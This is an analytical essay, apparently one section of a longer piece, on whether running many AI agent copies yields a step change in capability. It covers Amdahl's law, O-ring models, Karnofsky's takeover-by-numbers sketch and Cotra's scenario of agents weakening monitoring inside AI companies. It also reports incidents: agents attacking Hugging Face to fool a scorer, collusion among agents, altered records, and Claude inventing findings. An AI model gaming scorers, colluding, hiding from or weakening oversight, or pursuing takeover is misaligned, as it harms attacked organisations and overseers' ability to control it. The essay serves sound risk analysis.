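The combined speedup is 2.31, more than the 1.95 that comes from multiplying the separate speedups. Design takes up a third of the original project but 44% once searching and calls are removed, so faster design then helps more. The same engineering skill makes a lone engineer 1.46 times as fast, and someone already using many copies 1.73 times as fast.

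The fourth premise is right about this much, but the effect is too small to count as a step change. Making design 20 times as fast makes the whole project less than twice as fast. Even instant design would make the project only 2.4 times as fast, because delivery and testing would still take 25 days.

Throughput can sometimes shorten delivery too. If suppliers' delivery times for a critical part are spread evenly between 5 and 25 days, the quickest of ten suppliers takes about seven days on average, by the same formula that gives the lowest of ten prices. The project then takes 18 days, a speedup of 3.4. The saving would usually be smaller for a machine with many parts, because it can't be finished until the last part arrives.

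The times in the table also depend on the first machine working. Suppose half of all machines fail their tests, and each failure means a new round of design, delivery and testing. The engineer then needs 105 days on average, and the agents need 52. If better engineering raised the success rate to 90%, the agents' average would fall to 29 days. Building four different designs at once would instead reduce it to 28, because there is a 94% chance that at least one would work. Throughput can therefore substitute for reasoning quality, at the cost of four sets of parts. But this works only if the designs fail for different reasons, and copies of one model may all underestimate how hot the same motor gets.

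### A hundred projects at once

An engineer who built a hundred such machines one after another would need 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. Agents that ran all hundred projects at once would need 26 days, which is 231 times as fast and looks much more like a step change. But a company with a hundred engineers would need only 60 days, so the agents would be 2.31 times as fast as the company.

A shortage of money can also remove most of that advantage. Suppose the parts for each machine cost $20,000, the builder has $200,000, and the money comes back when a machine passes its tests. The builder can then buy parts for ten machines at a time, and must wait 25 days for delivery and testing before buying parts for the next ten. The agents finish all hundred machines in 251 days. A company with the same money and 20 engineers finishes in 285 days, because its engineers can prepare the next designs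 during each wait. Designing 20 times as fast therefore makes the whole programme only 1.14 times as fast.

Shared equipment has a similar effect. If each machine occupies a test bench for ten days, testing a hundred machines on four benches takes 250 days, however fast the designs arrive. A supplier that makes ten of the required motors a month takes ten months to supply a hundred.

Agents can still help a builder who is short of money by choosing better designs to build. If the builder can pay for only ten machines, agents could design a hundred and pick the ten that do best in a computer simulation. If design quality follows a normal distribution, those ten are on average about 1.7 standard deviations better than a typical design. This requires a simulation that predicts quality accurately, and making one takes considerable engineering skill.

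### The weakest link

In these examples, every task other than engineering already goes well enough. The economist Michael Kremer showed why this matters, as Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled production in which a mistake in any of several tasks can spoil the result. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which the failure of one type of seal destroyed. In its simplest form, the model multiplies the quality of the tasks:

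share of full value achieved = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is between 0 and 1, where 1 means the worker does the task perfectly. Suppose an agent scores 95% at searching, calling and purchasing, and its engineering improves from 5% to 95%. The table shows the effect of this improvement with and without another task that the agent does badly.

| Other tasks | Engineering at 5% | Engineering at 95% |
|---|---|---|
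| Searching, calling and purchasing | 4% | 81% |
| The same, plus judging what customers need, at 10% | 0.4% | 8% |

Both rows improve 19-fold, as much as the engineering did. The agent in the first row is now useful, because it achieves 81% of the possible value, but the one in the second row achieves only 8% and is mostly not useful. In the second row, making the engineering perfect would add less than half a percentage point, while raising judgement from 10% to 95% would bring the total to 77%. Better engineering therefore makes a step change only if engineering is the last serious weakness. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* applies the same reasoning to whole economies, where a problem at one point in a chain of production can greatly reduce output.

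A small improvement can produce a disproportionately large gain when it affects many tasks at once. If a job has 20 tasks and an agent does each at 90%, it achieves 12% of the full value. At 99% per task it achieves 82%, so a 10% improvement in quality makes the result nearly seven times as good. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* makes this point about workers, whose small reductions in error compound across every step. Capability could jump in the same way if engineering skill arrives together with greater reliability at everything else. But most of that jump would come from reasoning quality, and the argument starts from the assumption that agents could do without it.

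According to the encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory*, Kremer's model also makes the crucial assumption that several low-skill workers can't replace one high-skill worker. That kind of replacement is the main thing many copies offer, and it often works when there is a reliable verifier. An agent whose designs work 5% of the time has a 92% chance of producing at least one working design in 50 independent attempts. Where engineers have good automatic tests, throughput may already have made up for much of the missing skill. Judging what customers need has no such test, so it is more likely to remain the weak link.

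Even gradual improvement in machines can lead to sudden adoption, because firms may have to automate several tasks together or not at all (Gans and Goldfarb, *O-Ring Automation*, 2026). Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) add in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that the gain from automation depends on how many steps can be automated and on how those steps cluster.

The 60-day project shows how this could happen. Suppose the design changes ten times, and each time the human designer loses a day briefing the agents and another checking their results. Even with searching and calls automated, those 20 days bring the project to 65 days, longer than it took without agents. If agents do the design too, the handovers disappear and the project takes 26 days. A sensible company would wait until agents could design well enough and then hand over all three stages at once. Its output would jump even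 if the agents' design skill had improved only a little every month for years. This is probably the strongest argument for the fourth premise, but it requires agents to manage the whole chain without a person checking the intermediate work.

### Karnofsky's case for takeover by numbers

Karnofsky makes the boldest claim about what copies could do. In his post on Cold Takes, he sets aside why AI systems might turn against people and asks whether they could win if they did. He argues that they could kill, enslave or confine everyone without being cleverer than people. His sketch runs roughly as follows:

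1. The company that develops the first human-level AI runs several hundred million copies of it.
2. The copies earn money and make computing more efficient, which pays for more copies, perhaps billions.
3. Some copies secretly obtain property and servers that people can't shut down, by recruiting human allies or by faking their work records.
4. From there they develop weapons and break into other systems until they can overpower everyone else.

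Karnofsky compares this to a planet full of highly skilled people who attack civilisation over the internet. He doubts that a balance of power between companies or countries would help, because he assumes the AI systems on all sides would cooperate.

The post can't show that throughput and engineering skill are enough, because it assumes the copies have many other abilities. It assumes each copy can do anything a person can do from a computer, may be as capable as a highly paid scientist or trader, plans well and keeps secrets. In Kremer's terms, every link would already be at human level even with a single copy.

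The conclusion may not need such large numbers either. A hundred million copies are little better than ten at winning over one official. A firm that suddenly gained a million workers would struggle to organise them, and new products would still need prototypes, trials and approval from regulators. In his appendix, Karnofsky says a world with few AI systems would be more dangerous in many ways, since one system could copy itself with little competition for servers. In that case, the huge population would result from the system's early success, so it can't explain that success. Numbers would matter more later, for example to outmatch the people who defend computer networks or to run an economy without human workers.

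Large numbers also make secrets harder to keep. If copies run a hundred secret operations and each has an independent 5% chance of discovery, the chance that someone discovers at least one is 99.4%. Karnofsky expects that scattered incidents would not make the world give up AI, which is plausible. But a discovery can end the use of a particular model, as it did at OpenAI in July 2026.

### What copies may not supply

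Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects a future form of AI to work more like the brain, thinks today's models lack something more basic than engineering skill. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he points out that groups of people can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue, while groups of language models can't unless people repeatedly step in. If people were like current models, he writes, they would need angels to assign their tasks and keep the project on track.

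On this view, running more copies multiplies the abilities a model has but can't add ones it lacks. Byrnes compares AI to the human brain, one basic design that has produced farming, computers and spacecraft without anyone adapting it to each field. He thinks that a similarly general algorithm exists but hasn't been discovered, and that language models will never become one, though he doesn't argue for the claim about language models in the post.

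The software projects of 2026 partly fit his view. Bun's engineer had to correct his agents for most of 11 days, and the browser that agents built without help only "kind of works". But founding a company is a hard test. Very few groups of people pass it, and those that do can open bank accounts, sign contracts and borrow money. If an agent fails because it has no bank account, the cause isn't a lack of intelligence. A fairer test would give groups of agents the same permissions and money as human start-ups, and compare how often each succeeds.

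Byrnes expects a step change, but from a new kind of AI. He guesses that getting from its first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. If so, a firm with 30 researchers could do the work in a year, and having thousands of copies would hardly matter.

### Many researchers or fast ones

Byrnes contrasts his guess with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which the same step takes millions of person-years. In that scenario, 330,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher work at 57 times human speed in October 2027. They do about 1.6 million person-years of research in the month:

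330,000 × 57 / 12 ≈ 1.6 million

How much progress this produces depends on how well research divides among more people. Suppose research output grows as N^λ, where N is the number of researchers and λ would be 1 if they never duplicated each other's work or had to wait for it. If λ is 0.48, each doubling of N raises output by about 40%. Replacing a team of 100 with 330,000 copies then multiplies output by about 50, compared with 3,300 if λ is 1. In the month, the copies would do about 240 years of the team's work if λ is 0.48 and 15,700 years if λ is 1.

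Speed accounts for much of both figures. At ordinary human speed and with λ at 0.48, the 330,000 copies would do only about four years of the team's work in the month. A 57-fold increase in speed therefore contributes slightly more than a 3,300-fold increase in the number of workers. The value of 0.48 is illustrative, and the true value for such copies is unknown.

The need to run experiments is another limit. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and an idea that helps a small model can harm a large one. Many more copies can do useful work on the available chips if small experiments are usually reliable, but extra copies mainly compete for the same chips if only experiments near full scale are informative.

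One thought experiment on this question compares three companies, each with about 10 million chip-years of computing. The normal company has 4,000 researchers and a year. The slow company has 800 less able researchers and only a week, with far more chips running at once. The automated company has 200,000 researchers as good as the best people alive, and 50 years. If the slow company would achieve much less than the normal one, then research labour must matter even when computing is fixed, and the automated company should achieve much more.

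The comparison is not decisive. The slow company might fail because a large training run takes longer than a week, or because its methods were designed for a different mix of people and chips. The automated company also has better researchers and 50 times as long to think, advantages that agents with only high throughput and the ability to write software would lack. Even if it made spectacular progress, we couldn't tell how much came from having more researchers.

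### The espionage campaign of 2025

Two incidents give a rough indication of what throughput and skill each contribute. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps.

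Running many AI jobs in parallel mainly lets a few people pursue many targets at once. In Anthropic's two detailed examples, the AI worked for one to six hours on a stage that took a person two to 20 minutes to review. At those rates, one person could supervise roughly 18 to 30 jobs at a time. Anthropic estimates that people supplied 10–20% of the effort overall, which implies a smaller gain of five to ten times.

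Having many targets also made a low success rate acceptable. If "a handful" means five, each attack had about a one in six chance of success. Those odds are poor for an attacker who needs one particular target, but a group that wanted intelligence from any of thirty was likely to succeed several times.

The copies of Claude would have been useless without considerable technical skill, since each had to work for hours between reviews. They did not have to invent new techniques, because the attackers relied overwhelmingly on existing tools. Claude's judgement was weaker than its technical skill. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check every claimed result. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

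This is a large saving in expert labour, but Anthropic's account can't show whether it was a step change. State-sponsored hackers attacked many organisations before they had AI, and nobody knows how many of the thirty this group would have broken into without it.

### The Hugging Face incident

No person chose the target in the July 2026 incident. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skill with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

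Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. METR concludes that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Having many agents helped in ways beyond allowing more attempts. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own chances at their task so that the others could learn from the result. A lone agent can't do this, because there are no other agents to use what it learns. The attack also depended on agents sharing their findings. One agent found an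 initial weakness, another confirmed it, and hundreds then left other work to build on it.

Running so many agents also wasted a lot of effort. Agents duplicated each other's work and sometimes came into conflict, and METR could not determine how much their coordination helped and how much it distracted them. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task. But they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they spent days trying to defeat that check. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never put such a check in place and the answers would have been accepted, but the agents did not correct their mistake, even with over a thousand of them working on the problem.

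METR found no sign that the agents achieved their overall aim in the period it studied. OpenAI writes that the collective "successfully completed its objectives", which is true of breaking into Hugging Face but not of fooling the scorer in general. The agents could carry out very difficult technical steps, but they misjudged what they needed to do.

Skill still determined what the group could attempt. A thousand copies of a model without hacking skill would have had much less to share. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents, among other abilities. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argued in July that the attack's speed and autonomy were new but its techniques were familiar. METR later described how the agents had cooperated, which was also new.

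Copies of the same model also tended to behave alike. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their task. Among hundreds of human employees, more would probably have refused or reported it. The behaviour also depended on the agents' instructions and software. OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with those that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

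Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, who also wrote the report behind Karnofsky's computing estimates, is more pessimistic. She writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating seen six months earlier. She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, which could recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually take control of AI development. Governments and armies might by then depend on the same systems.

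Readers of her post asked how control of a company would turn into physical power, and this last step is the least detailed. Her 50% refers mainly to what agents were willing to do, such as cooperate on a large scale and conceal their actions, rather than to their abilities, which she expects to improve very quickly. The July agents mainly tried to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people. To take over, they would have to choose the right goal, keep it secret and adjust their plans for months. That would require much better judgement and engineering, so her argument, like Karnofsky's, assumes better reasoning than the fourth premise does.

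### Defenders can run copies too

Hugging Face also used many agents in its defence. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an AI system for sorting security alerts helped detect the attack. The company then had agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and reconstructed what had happened in hours rather than the usual days.

Large attacks are also easier to notice. If each of 17,000 actions has a one in 10,000 chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is about 82%. The defender still has to recognise that alarm among many false ones and respond before the attacker finishes. Agents can help the defender do both.

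Amdahl's law nevertheless tends to favour the attacker. Suppose a company needs a day to find a flaw in its software, a day to write a patch and eight days to test and install it. If agents find the flaw and write the patch instantly, the whole process becomes only 1.25 times as fast. An attacker who needs one day to find the flaw and another to exploit it can use agents to shorten both steps.

But a company can search its own systems before anyone attacks, and fixing one flaw stops every attacking copy that relies on it. If both sides use the same model, their shared errors help the defender, whose copies will tend to find the flaws that the attacker's copies would have found. OpenAI recommends that organisations run such agents continuously, because ordinary changes to a system can introduce new flaws. It also recommends several independent safeguards, so that one mistake does not expose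 everything.

Investigating an attack by many agents can be expensive, even with automated help. METR's investigators used about $400,000 of computing in six days to examine roughly 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages, or around $300 per transcript. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. An automated search for altered records found 96 affected transcripts but missed several others.

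Safety filters may also stop defenders from using the best models. Hugging Face first sent its evidence to commercial models, but their filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack material. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model. Running it on its own computers also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house. A small organisation may lack the chips and staff to do this at short notice, so it would need to arrange access to a suitable model before an attack.
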